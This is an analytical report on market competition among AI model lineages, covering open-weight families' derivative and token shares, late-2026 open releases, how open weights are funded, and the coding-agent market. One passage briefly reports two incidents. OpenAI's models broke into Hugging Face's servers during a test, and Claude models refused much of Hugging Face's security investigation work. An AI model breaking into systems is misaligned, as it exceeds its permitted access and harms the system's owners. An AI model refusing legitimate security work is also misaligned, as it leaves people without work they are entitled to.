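DeepSeek has fallen further. Its V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but in October 2026 its best model, V4.1 Flash 1017, was 26 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. A month later, that model was still one of the two most used on OpenRouter. A lineage can evidently fall far behind the frontier and stay in the market, at least when its models are cheap.

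Google and Meta recovered by releasing much better models, which they could fund from their other businesses, so neither recovery passes the rarity test.

Frequent changes of leader among a few developers could mean that they form a stable group or that they are in a race that one of them will win. If three developers each had the same chance of producing the next leading model, two-thirds of new leading models would be expected to come from a different developer from the last. In general, the expected fraction is 1 minus the HHI of the developers' chances. If one developer had a 70 percent chance each time and the other two had 15 percent each, the HHI would be 0.535 and the fraction would still be 46.5 percent.

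The observed figure on the Intelligence Index is three out of six, which either case could easily produce. But a count of lead changes alone doesn't show how much one company led. Anthropic made five of the seven leading versions counted there in 2026, close to the 70 percent in the unequal case. It was first or tied for first in every ranking from June on except the one in early November, and Raschka found Fable 5.2 still ahead on December 3.

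Arena's votes favor Google instead, and neither developer's lead has grown steadily. A developer might also have a stronger unreleased model, which none of these rankings would show.

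## Open-weight families from Mistral to Qwen

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people download them, adapt them and often publish the results. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, a website that hosts about two million models and counts their downloads. Its records show which families programmers and researchers build on. Sales figures mostly don't measure this because the weights are usually free.

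### Three leaders in just over two years

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models from November 2023 to March 2026. Lambert campaigns for American open models, and one aim of the report is to encourage investment in open models. Anyone who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can tag its parent model, and Lambert and Brand used these tags to calculate each family's monthly share of new derivatives. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer.

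| Month | Leading family | Share of new derivatives | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 2.0 to 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Llama | 44% | 2.5 to 5.2 |
| February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | 1.9 to 2.0 |

The ranges cover every possible split among the other families. In February 2026, Qwen's 69 percent share contributed 0.476 (0.69²) to the HHI, Llama's 11 percent added 0.012, and the remaining 20 percent added at most 0.04. The index was therefore close to 0.5, and the effective number of families was about 2.

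The French company Mistral took an early lead with Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta took the lead in 2024 with Llama 3 and 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, released that September, began drawing developers away from both. Qwen 3 followed in April 2025, the same month as Llama 4, after which Llama's adoption stalled. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the most common parent model as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, and Llama led for the rest of the year.

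The February 2026 figure may overstate how concentrated derivatives have become, because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share since May 2025 as 40 percent or more and slowly growing, with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10 percent each and everyone else well below that. If Qwen had exactly 40 percent, the effective number would be between 4.5 and 5.6. The trend still points towards concentration, since even the lowest possible figure for August 2024 is above the February 2026 figure.

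Mistral and Google kept publishing new models, so a family can fall behind even when its developer hasn't given up. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models' lead over the best American ones was much smaller in quality than in adoption. They suggest that a small lead in quality can create a large lead in use, because people pick the best open model by default. A developer's shortage of computing power could limit the use of a leading closed model, but not of open weights such as Qwen, which people download and run on their own computers.

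### Tokens moved the other way

Use of open-weight models on OpenRouter became less concentrated over much of the same period. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6 percent of open-weight tokens in June 2025, which puts the effective number at 1.75 or lower. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 percent, and the effective number was between 3.8 and 5.2. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2 percent that month, after releasing its MiMo-V2-Flash model the month before.

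The models that people rented most were hardly ever the ones they adapted and published. In February 2026, Chinese families accounted for 70 percent of new derivatives and Qwen alone for 69 percent, which left about 1 percent for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers.

Ease of switching probably explains part of the difference. An aggregator's customers can change models easily, so a strong release can take a quarter of the market in weeks. People who fine-tune models have prepared data, scripts and hardware for a particular base model, and often want one small enough to train cheaply, so they have more reason to stay with a family and adopt its next version.

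DeepSeek later recovered, and by November 2026 its models were the most used on OpenRouter. But they were new versions, so this recovery doesn't pass the rarity test either.

### What was left of Llama

Llama had 37.4 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August, according to Lambert and Brand. OpenRouter gave them figures only for the ten most used open-weight models each month, so "none" means that no Llama model was in the top ten. One just outside it could still have had substantial use. In January 2026, if Xiaomi's whole share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, the other nine models shared 72.8 percent, so the smallest of them had at most 8 percent. A Llama model in eleventh place could have had nearly that much.

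Other measures suggest that Llama was still widely used. About a tenth of new derivatives between May 2025 and March 2026 were based on Llama, although Meta released few models. Llama's total downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million the following March. In May 2026 the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion parameters was still Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released almost two years earlier.

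The download figures are the weakest of these signs. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including automated ones. Programmers commonly set up tests that run whenever they change their code, and a test that loads a model can add a download each time. An old model can therefore keep appearing in the download figures for years because nobody has updated a test. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests kept downloading OPT-125M, a small early model from Meta that hardly anyone used.

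Download counts also understate some of the heaviest use. If a company downloads a model once and uses it to answer millions of customers, that may count as a single download. Repeated automatic requests add most to the download counts of small models, and Qwen has many small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral.

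Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their download figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, so their data may exaggerate recent growth. This affects Qwen more than Llama, because most of Qwen's downloads came later.

New derivatives are a better sign of persistence because somebody had to adapt a model to make each one. Llama's plateau at 10 percent is also unusual in AI competition because its developer did little to sustain it. Google regained first place on the leaderboards with a better model, whereas Llama held a steady share with much the same products. Llama could suit some developers better than Qwen does, or the cause could be habit, since people following old tutorials and training scripts would keep using the same parent model. Ten months is too short to distinguish between these explanations.

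Competitive exclusion needs a slightly different meaning for open weights. In Gause's tubes, *P. caudatum* died out, but a hospital's fine-tuned Llama would still work if Meta never released another model. A model family can still lose its share of new activity, so exclusion can appear in monthly derivatives and tokens but not in cumulative downloads, which never fall.

### Large models and small ones

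Qwen and DeepSeek seem to divide the market by model size. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek had 47 percent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, while Qwen had 44 percent among models with fewer than 10 billion. They call the two families' roles complementary.

There is good reason to expect niches among open-weight models, regardless of which families survived, because a model must fit in the computer's memory. An ordinary laptop can run a compressed model with 8 billion parameters but not DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, so the larger model can't replace the smaller one on that machine. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

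The table covers the ten most downloaded models in each size class, from their list of May 23, 2026. It adds up downloads by the family in each model's name, so a Qwen model fine-tuned by DeepSeek counts as Qwen.

| Parameters (billions) | Total downloads of the top ten | Largest family | Second-largest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 299 million | Qwen, 62% | Gemma, 18% |
| 1–5 | 844 million | Qwen, 81% | Llama, 19% |
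| 7–9 | 650 million | Qwen, 45% | Llama, 41% |
| 10–50 | 276 million | Qwen, 49% | GPT-OSS, 25% |
| 50–100 | 87 million | Llama, 60% | Qwen, 32% |
| 100–250 | 78 million | GPT-OSS, 48% | Mistral, 27% |
| Over 250 | 119 million | DeepSeek, 60% | Llama, 21% |

Lambert and Brand write that Qwen has a significant lead in every class except the largest models. But by this count, Qwen also trails Llama among models with 50 to 100 billion parameters and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, among those with 100 to 250 billion. These are lifetime totals, which favor older models, so Llama's position is probably weaker than it looks.

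If each family had an advantage in its own size class, outsiders should struggle there. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric helps to check this. It divides a model's downloads at a certain age by the downloads that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class had at that age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m in the first t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count in size class b at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-placed model.

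Some developers did well in classes where they were not already established. A DeepSeek model with 3 billion parameters, built to read text in images, scored 15.5 two weeks after release in a class that Qwen dominates. A Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored 10.7 at the same age in DeepSeek's class, where DeepSeek's own V3.2 stayed below 1. The larger GPT-OSS model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, although OpenAI had no earlier family of open language models on this scale.

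Size therefore separates users much better than it separates lineages. Someone with a laptop can't switch to a giant model, but Alibaba can train a giant model and DeepSeek can train a small one. The division between the two companies mostly reflects what each has chosen to release so far, so it doesn't protect either from competition the way eating yeast protected *P. bursaria*.

### The whole of Hugging Face

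Longpre and colleagues studied 851,000 models of every kind, including those that generate images, recognize speech or classify text, using download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of them work for Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal data. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, to exclude those made by tests of software such as vLLM.

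Concentration was highest at the start. For 2021, the study seems to give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers. These values must be the other way round, because the United States alone had over 60 percent of downloads, which puts the index for countries above 0.36. An index of 0.3 for developers is equivalent to a market split equally among about 3.3 developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads in those years.

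Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, came out in 2022. Thousands of people published their own versions, often to imitate a particular artistic style, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 percent to more than half. Concentration fell until 2024 and began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen became popular.

In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads of new models and Qwen had 4.6 percent. Lambert and Brand's regional totals add up to 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, and Qwen had 942 million of them, or 46 percent. They also mention a total of over 3 billion, which would make Qwen's share about 31 percent. Both studies use Hugging Face's records, so the gap in Qwen's share must come from how they count.

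The largest difference is the denominator. Text generation accounted for about 20 percent of downloads in 2025 in the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined closely. If all of DeepSeek's and Qwen's downloads were for text generation, their 14 percent share of downloads across the whole site would be roughly 70 percent of text-generation downloads. This is a crude upper limit, because the two percentages come from different samples and both developers also release other kinds of models.

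Longpre and colleagues also attribute many downloads of Qwen models to other publishers. Three groups that convert other developers' models into more efficient formats together had over 22 percent of downloads, and one of the ten most downloaded new models was a compressed Qwen 2.5 under another publisher's name. The study's data also end just before Qwen's fastest growth. Qwen's total in Lambert and Brand's count nearly tripled between September 2025 and March 2026.

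The two studies disagree about which family is ahead. DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share in Longpre and colleagues' ranking, but Lambert and Brand put Qwen far in front. Removing repeated requests and old models presumably lowers Qwen's count more than DeepSeek's, since software often loads Qwen's small models automatically. Longpre and colleagues come closer to counting the people who chose a model, while Lambert and Brand come closer to counting how often machines downloaded one. Qwen's lead in downloads is therefore less impressive than its lead in derivatives.

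### Family trees and inherited traits

A derivative can have derivatives of its own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps these relationships across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 derived directly from IBM's model, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had derivatives.

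Laufer and colleagues then measured how similar related models were, using metadata such as licence, languages and intended task. They turned each model's metadata into a list of word frequencies, gave more weight to rare words, and compared the lists. Models from the same tree had much more similar metadata than random pairs did.

But siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. If changes were random, two siblings would each drift away from the parent separately and end up further from each other than from it. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction.

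In about 15 percent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child's licence differed from its parent's. The change was usually from a restrictive licence, such as Llama's or Gemma's, to a permissive one, and some of these changes may have broken the parent's licence terms. Children of multilingual models tended to list only one or a few languages, most often English. The children's documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

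Uploaders write a model's metadata, so two models with the same labels may behave very differently. The trends are still relevant to niche partitioning. If fine-tuning sent Llama's descendants towards one set of uses and Qwen's towards another, the families would compete less over time. Laufer and colleagues pooled all families, so they couldn't test this directly, but a general drift towards permissively licensed models for English speakers doesn't suggest such a split.

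Some models also have more than one parent. Developers can merge the weights of two models, and the result belongs to both families. Merges are rare, so they do little to blur the boundaries between families.

The ten largest trees grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. A parent model attracts most of its derivatives during a limited period, so a family can keep its share of new derivatives only if someone keeps paying to train new parent models.

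### Open releases in late 2026

Three developers in three countries released very large open-weight models within five weeks. Mistral published Large 4 on October 29. It has a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The weights came out two days later than planned, after what *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as three weeks of extra training.

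Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At 3 trillion parameters, it was three times the size of Large 4. It had passed models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta on Artificial Analysis's index in October (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. It was Amazon's first open-weight model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In Amazon's (2026) comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on the programming test DeepSWE, ahead of Ergo at 74.2 and Mistral Large 4 at 59.1. On a private test built from Amazon's own work, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon chose both tests and ran most of the evaluations itself.

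Developers could evidently still enter this part of the market in late 2026. Amazon says it built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”*). Mistral told Nolan that it trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, a fraction of what its competitors use (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A high minimum scale may keep small developers out of the market for leading models, but it hasn't yet kept them out of the market for large open-weight ones.

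All three models are in the size class where DeepSeek was strongest in the spring, and none competes directly with the small Qwen models that people adapt most.

Alibaba launched its best model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is a weaker sign of retreat from open weights than it may seem, because no Max version appears among the most downloaded Qwen models in Lambert and Brand's lists. Qwen became the most popular parent model without one. Its position would be at risk only if Alibaba also stopped releasing small models.

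Meta has apparently continued to release open weights under a new name. Amazon's comparison of open-weight models includes Muse Spark Open, which is presumably Meta's, since Meta calls its current models Muse. It scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, below Mistral Large 4. If lineages are defined by developer, Muse continues the Llama lineage, and Llama's token share understates the strength of Meta's lineage.

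Governments may also affect which families survive. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee, both Republicans who favor restricting Chinese technology, ran the inquiry together. They concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American developer offered an equivalent. Amazon released Ergo 11 days later.

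The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Such a ban would partition the market by law, reserving some uses for American and European model families no matter how good or cheap Qwen became.

### Who pays for open weights

Most users of open-weight models don't pay the developers. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese models, and neither has paid a Chinese developer anything. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), citing the chairmen's report, describes how Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.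 DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families.

A family of open-weight models can therefore spread through thousands of companies without earning its developer enough money to train the next version. The developer then needs other funding, and the source of that funding largely determines how secure the family's future is.

Amazon hopes to make money from Ergo by selling computing. Ergo's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model for free, including in commercial products, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable-use rules. Amazon also sells access to Ergo through its cloud service, at $1 per million prompt tokens and $3 per million completion tokens, and has optimized the model for its own chips. A faster version runs only on Amazon's newest hardware, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.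 If free weights bring in enough cloud customers, Amazon has a reason to keep releasing them.

Mistral promotes its models as a way to avoid depending on closed developers. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks. Pierre Stock of Mistral told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare mainly want assurance that nobody can cut off their access, which open weights provide because nobody can withdraw them once they are public. Stock was promoting a product, but Nolan also describes a case that didn't involve Mistral. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July, Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with Claude models. The Claude models refused much of the work, and the team switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

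Both examples are evidence of a niche for open weights that doesn't depend on price or on who has survived so far. But they show demand for open-weight models as a group. A company worried about losing access could choose Large 4, Ergo or Kimi, so this demand doesn't help keep these families distinct.

State support matters more in China. Leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing, according to the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen also accuse them of training on the outputs of American models, which would lower the cost of catching up. Their case for restrictions is stronger if Chinese prices look artificial, but other sources agree that Beijing has strategic reasons for its support. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight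 Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American limits on chip exports and a way to spread Chinese technical standards. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robots generate data for training better ones.

Chinese developers have several commercial strategies too, but their long-term viability is uncertain, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. For now, some model families rely on subsidies. Qwen's 69 percent share of new derivatives shows that developers prefer it when it is free, but not that it could support itself or keep its lead if Alibaba had to charge for it.

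Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A change in Chinese policy could affect Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi's MiMo at the same time. Chinese models had 72.7 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, so the effective number of four or five families overstates how independent the market's suppliers are.

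If a developer stopped releasing weights or left the market, its existing models would remain available, and other companies could keep developing them for years, publicly or privately. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi and sold it under its own name. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Private derivatives like this don't appear in Hugging Face's records, so Kimi may have more derivatives than its tiny share of the public ones suggests.

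Llama is the closest test, although Meta slowed its releases rather than stopping them. Llama's recorded share of tokens disappeared within seven months, while its share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent to around 10 percent and stayed there. Businesses take longer to replace a model that is built deeply into their systems. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that is part of a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

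## Coding

Programmers use language models to write, test and repair software, and businesses spend more on this than on any other AI application. Anthropic's Claude is the lineage most closely associated with coding. If coding is a niche, Claude could keep it while other lineages rely on conversation, search or translation. But coding may be the main source of income that every AI developer needs, in which case Claude's lead puts it in direct competition with all the others.

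### Overlapping specialists in 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming rose from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent late in the year. The first figure is less reliable because OpenRouter began labelling requests consistently only in May. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of programming spending for most of the period, and first fell below that level in the week of November 17. Google's share stayed at about 15 percent, while OpenAI's rose from about 2 percent in July to 8 percent.

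These shares leave out xAI, which gave its models away for part of the period. The study also describes them as shares of spending in its text but as shares of requests under its chart. The difference matters because a free model can process the most code without earning any revenue, and Demirer and colleagues found that xAI overtook Anthropic in programming tokens.

The study also breaks down each model developer's tokens by type of use. Programming and technology together made up more than 80 percent of Claude's tokens. Programming alone was often above 80 percent of xAI's and between 40 and 60 percent of Qwen's. By late 2025 it was 29 percent of OpenAI's and about 18 percent of Google's. People used DeepSeek mostly for role-play and casual chat, though its programming share rose slowly towards the end of summer.

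At the end of 2025, programming made up about half of all use on the platform and a similar share of Qwen's use, so Qwen did not specialize in programming relative to the platform. Programming's share of use was about 1.6 times the platform-wide share for xAI, about 0.6 times for OpenAI and less than 0.4 times for Google.

A lineage can specialize in a use that its rivals also depend on. Claude had nothing like the yeast that protected *P. bursaria*, since xAI had almost the same mix of uses and even the less specialized lineages did a large absolute amount of coding work. Specialization also made Claude more vulnerable to losing programming work, which made up less than a fifth of Google's tokens on OpenRouter but possibly most of Claude's.

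Programming might contain smaller niches, such as quick edits done with a cheap model and long, difficult jobs done with an expensive one. That would explain why use of Claude Sonnet 4 kept growing when xAI's cheap coding model arrived. The OpenRouter data can't show whether this is true, because more than two-thirds of programming tokens are labeled only "Programming/Other", and the classifier reads just the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, although programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens.

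### Claude Code, Codex and their rivals in 2026

Most AI coding work now goes through coding agents, programs that let a model read a project's files, change them, run commands and check the results. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex and Google has Antigravity. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, by contrast, developed as products that offer models from several developers.

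For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which sells its own programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional programmers between May and July 2026. It found that 39 percent used Claude Code at work, up from 18 percent in January. Codex rose from 3 to 16 percent over the same months. Copilot's share was 21 percent, down from 29 percent a year before, and Cursor's fell from 18 to 12 percent. Antigravity stayed at 6 percent worldwide, although 15 percent of Indian programmers used it.

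The main source on spending is Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which combines a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers with the firm's own market estimates. Menlo, an Anthropic investor, puts annualized business spending on coding tools at $34 billion in September 2026, 7.7 times the level a year earlier. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) attributes $24 billion of that, or 70 percent, to Claude Code and Codex. Their combined revenue had been about $1 billion the year before. Spending on all other coding products grew 2.9-fold, to about $10 billion, but their share fell from more than three-quarters to 30 percent.

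虎嗅网's *AI编程工具竞争加剧* (2026) reports that Claude Code accounted for 88.9 percent of tokens in a small sample of 100 heavy users of coding agents, according to data from the tracking service CostHawk. But Claude Code used about three times as many tokens as Codex on the same benchmark tasks. If all the other tools used as few tokens per task as Codex, Claude Code's share of the work done would be about 73 percent.

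Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) credits Claude Code with 83 percent of the 225.8 million changes to public code on GitHub that Amplifying could attribute to an agent by December 1. The comparison is unfair to Codex, because Amplifying counts Codex's pull requests, each of which can contain many separate changes (commits). The count also excludes private code, which is most of what companies write.

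| Source | What it counts | Claude Code | Codex | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Programmers using each tool at work | 39% | 16% | Copilot 21%, Cursor 12%, Antigravity 6% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Business spending | 70% together with Codex | – | 30% |
| 虎嗅网, mid-2026 | Tokens of 100 heavy users | 89% | – | 11% together with Codex |
| Amplifying, December 2026 | Attributed changes to public code | 83% | – | Cursor and Replit Agent 11% together |

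As with ChatGPT among consumers, the leader's share is much larger when measured by how heavily people use a product than by how many use it. The user shares of the seven tools that JetBrains reports give an effective number of 4.8, while Amplifying's figures give about 1.4. Both numbers are for tools rather than model lineages, so a programmer who picks Claude inside Copilot or Cursor adds to the Claude lineage without appearing under Claude Code.

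a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that Copilot is still the most common coding tool among large companies, and that 65 percent of them prefer to buy from an existing supplier when they can. This finding and Menlo's estimate that companies built around AI receive 96 percent of coding revenue could both be true, because many large firms may have Copilot subscriptions that cost little compared with the bills of a few teams running agents all day. Existing contracts seem to give Copilot a niche, but this protects the product rather than any particular model lineage, since Microsoft can change the models behind it.

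Coding makes up 44 percent of the $77.3 billion that Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI applications. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, according to Kharazian. Google is the best evidence that a lineage can remain competitive without many coding customers. Few programmers use its Antigravity tool, and its share of business API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in Menlo's figures, yet its models led leaderboards in the autumn and answer the public's searches. Google can fund its models from advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business to fund them, and both have moved towards the customers who pay most.

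### Why a coding lead might grow

One argument that a lead in coding reinforces itself is that customers generate training data as they use the product. A coding session can record what the programmer asked for, what the model tried and whether the program then worked, which is close to ideal training material. Cursor's experience gives this some support. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on coding problems inside a copy of the working Cursor product, with the same tools. The team also built a test from its own engineers' sessions. Its typical task required changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and came with a much shorter description. Real sessions evidently contain problems that public tests lack. But these sessions came from Cursor's own staff, so a developer doesn't need millions of customers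 to collect such problems.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns both Cursor and xAI's successor SpaceXAI, has said that Grok improved significantly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. Musk was about to buy Cursor at the time and had reason to praise the data. Even if he is right, having such data is a poor guarantee that the leading company will stay ahead. Cursor had years of coding sessions and still lost users to Claude Code, and SpaceX, a trailing competitor, could get the data by buying Cursor.

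A lead in coding can also grow through revenue, because money from programmers pays for the chips that train the next model. Anthropic's share of business API spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, which is consistent with this. But OpenAI's share also rose, from 27 to 31 percent, and Google and SpaceX can keep training models without coding revenue.

Developers also use their own models to build the next ones, so the best coding model could speed up its maker's research. This advantage depends on how good the model is and hardly at all on how many customers it has. Even a model that is never sold could provide it, so the evidence has to come from measurements inside the laboratories.

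Rojas also points to habit, arguing that once a team has built its tests and review procedures around one model, renewing the contract is easier than retraining everybody. This is plausible for large companies and fits Copilot's position there, but it fits the JetBrains survey less well. Copilot lost more than a quarter of its share of programmers in a year, and Cursor lost a third of its share in about six months, so any habits these tools had created were not strong enough to prevent these losses.

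### Why it might erode

Codex's growth is the clearest sign that programmers still switch or add tools. OpenAI celebrated 5 million Codex users around the start of June 2026, and 钛媒体's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* put active users at 20 million by late August. Paid ChatGPT subscriptions include Codex, so some of these people may have tried it only because it cost nothing extra, and the two counts may define users differently. JetBrains' fivefold increase is better evidence because it comes from a separate survey and covers use at work.

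Claude Code also grew, so most of Codex's new users probably didn't come from a shrinking rival. Where programmers did move from Claude Code, 虎嗅网 names usage limits as the main reason. Anthropic caps how much a subscriber can use in a given period, and only 56 percent of CostHawk's heavy users relied on Claude Code alone. If Anthropic sets these caps because it is short of computing power, they would be a stabilizing mechanism, one of the few candidates in these markets. But the evidence is a single small sample, and OpenAI limits Codex use too. The effect would also disappear if Anthropic bought enough chips.

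Programmers have on the whole moved away from tools that let them choose among models, even though easy switching should weaken any leading lineage. Copilot and Cursor, which made that choice easy, lost users while Claude Code and Codex gained them. There are exceptions to the trend. OpenCode, an open-source agent that offers a choice of models, had reached 7 percent of programmers by mid-2026, and JetBrains now puts Claude's agent, Codex, Copilot and OpenCode side by side in its own editors. Programmers may prefer an agent whose maker designed the model and the surrounding software together, or the big developers may simply offer more use for the money.

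Menlo found that open-weight models' share of American businesses' tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. These prices are consistent with Menlo's figures, since 19 percent of tokens at $0.13 and 81 percent at $0.70 gives open-weight models just over 4 percent of spending. The figures cover all business uses, so they don't show how widely open-weight models are used for coding.

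Users of open-weight coding models switch readily. On OpenRouter, Chinese models generated most of the open-weight programming tokens in mid-2025. Western models had overtaken them by the last quarter, but the Western share then slipped. A company that attracts users with a cheap model can expect to lose some of them to the next cheap release.

Budget pressure may matter more. Kharazian reports that spending by engineering teams had slipped from its summer highs by October 2026 even though usage kept rising, so Claude Code and Codex may soon be able to grow only by taking business from each other. SpaceXAI, which Kharazian thinks is following Anthropic's route from coding into the wider business market, would add to the pressure.

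### How Cursor changed its underlying models

Cursor launched in 2023 as a code editor built around other companies' models. An employee quoted in 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* said Cursor's purchases had once provided 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's executives reportedly assured Cursor that Claude Code was mainly a research project. By February 2026, Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year, about $500 million more than Cursor. Cursor was by then buying its most important input from its strongest competitor and losing money on what it sold.

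Cursor responded by training its own models. It had released the first, Composer, in October 2025. Willison noticed at the time that Cursor didn't say in the announcement whether Composer started from somebody else's open weights, and that a Cursor researcher avoided the question when asked. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting and told employees that the company needed its own models.

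Composer 2, the model built on Moonshot's Kimi, followed in March. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. Cursor trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

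An experiment in the report helps explain why a company in this position would change lineages. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The advantage of a better starting point therefore lasts into the finished product, which is a reason to adopt a better base whenever one appears. Cursor tested its method on Qwen but sold a product based on Kimi, so the method was not tied to one family's weights.

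Composer 2.5, released in May, is still built on Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it equalled those two closed models on a public coding test and on Cursor's own, at $0.50 per million prompt tokens and $2.50 per million completion tokens. Cursor emphasized that 85 percent of the computing budget had gone into its additional training, but the model still belongs to the Kimi lineage.

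In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In June, 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台* (2026) reported that Cursor and SpaceXAI were training a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters from scratch, so it would not be based on Kimi's weights. Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) described Grok 4.5, released in July, as the first model SpaceXAI had trained with Cursor. Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that the sale was complete, and presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early example of what the two companies could build together. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reported that Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors.

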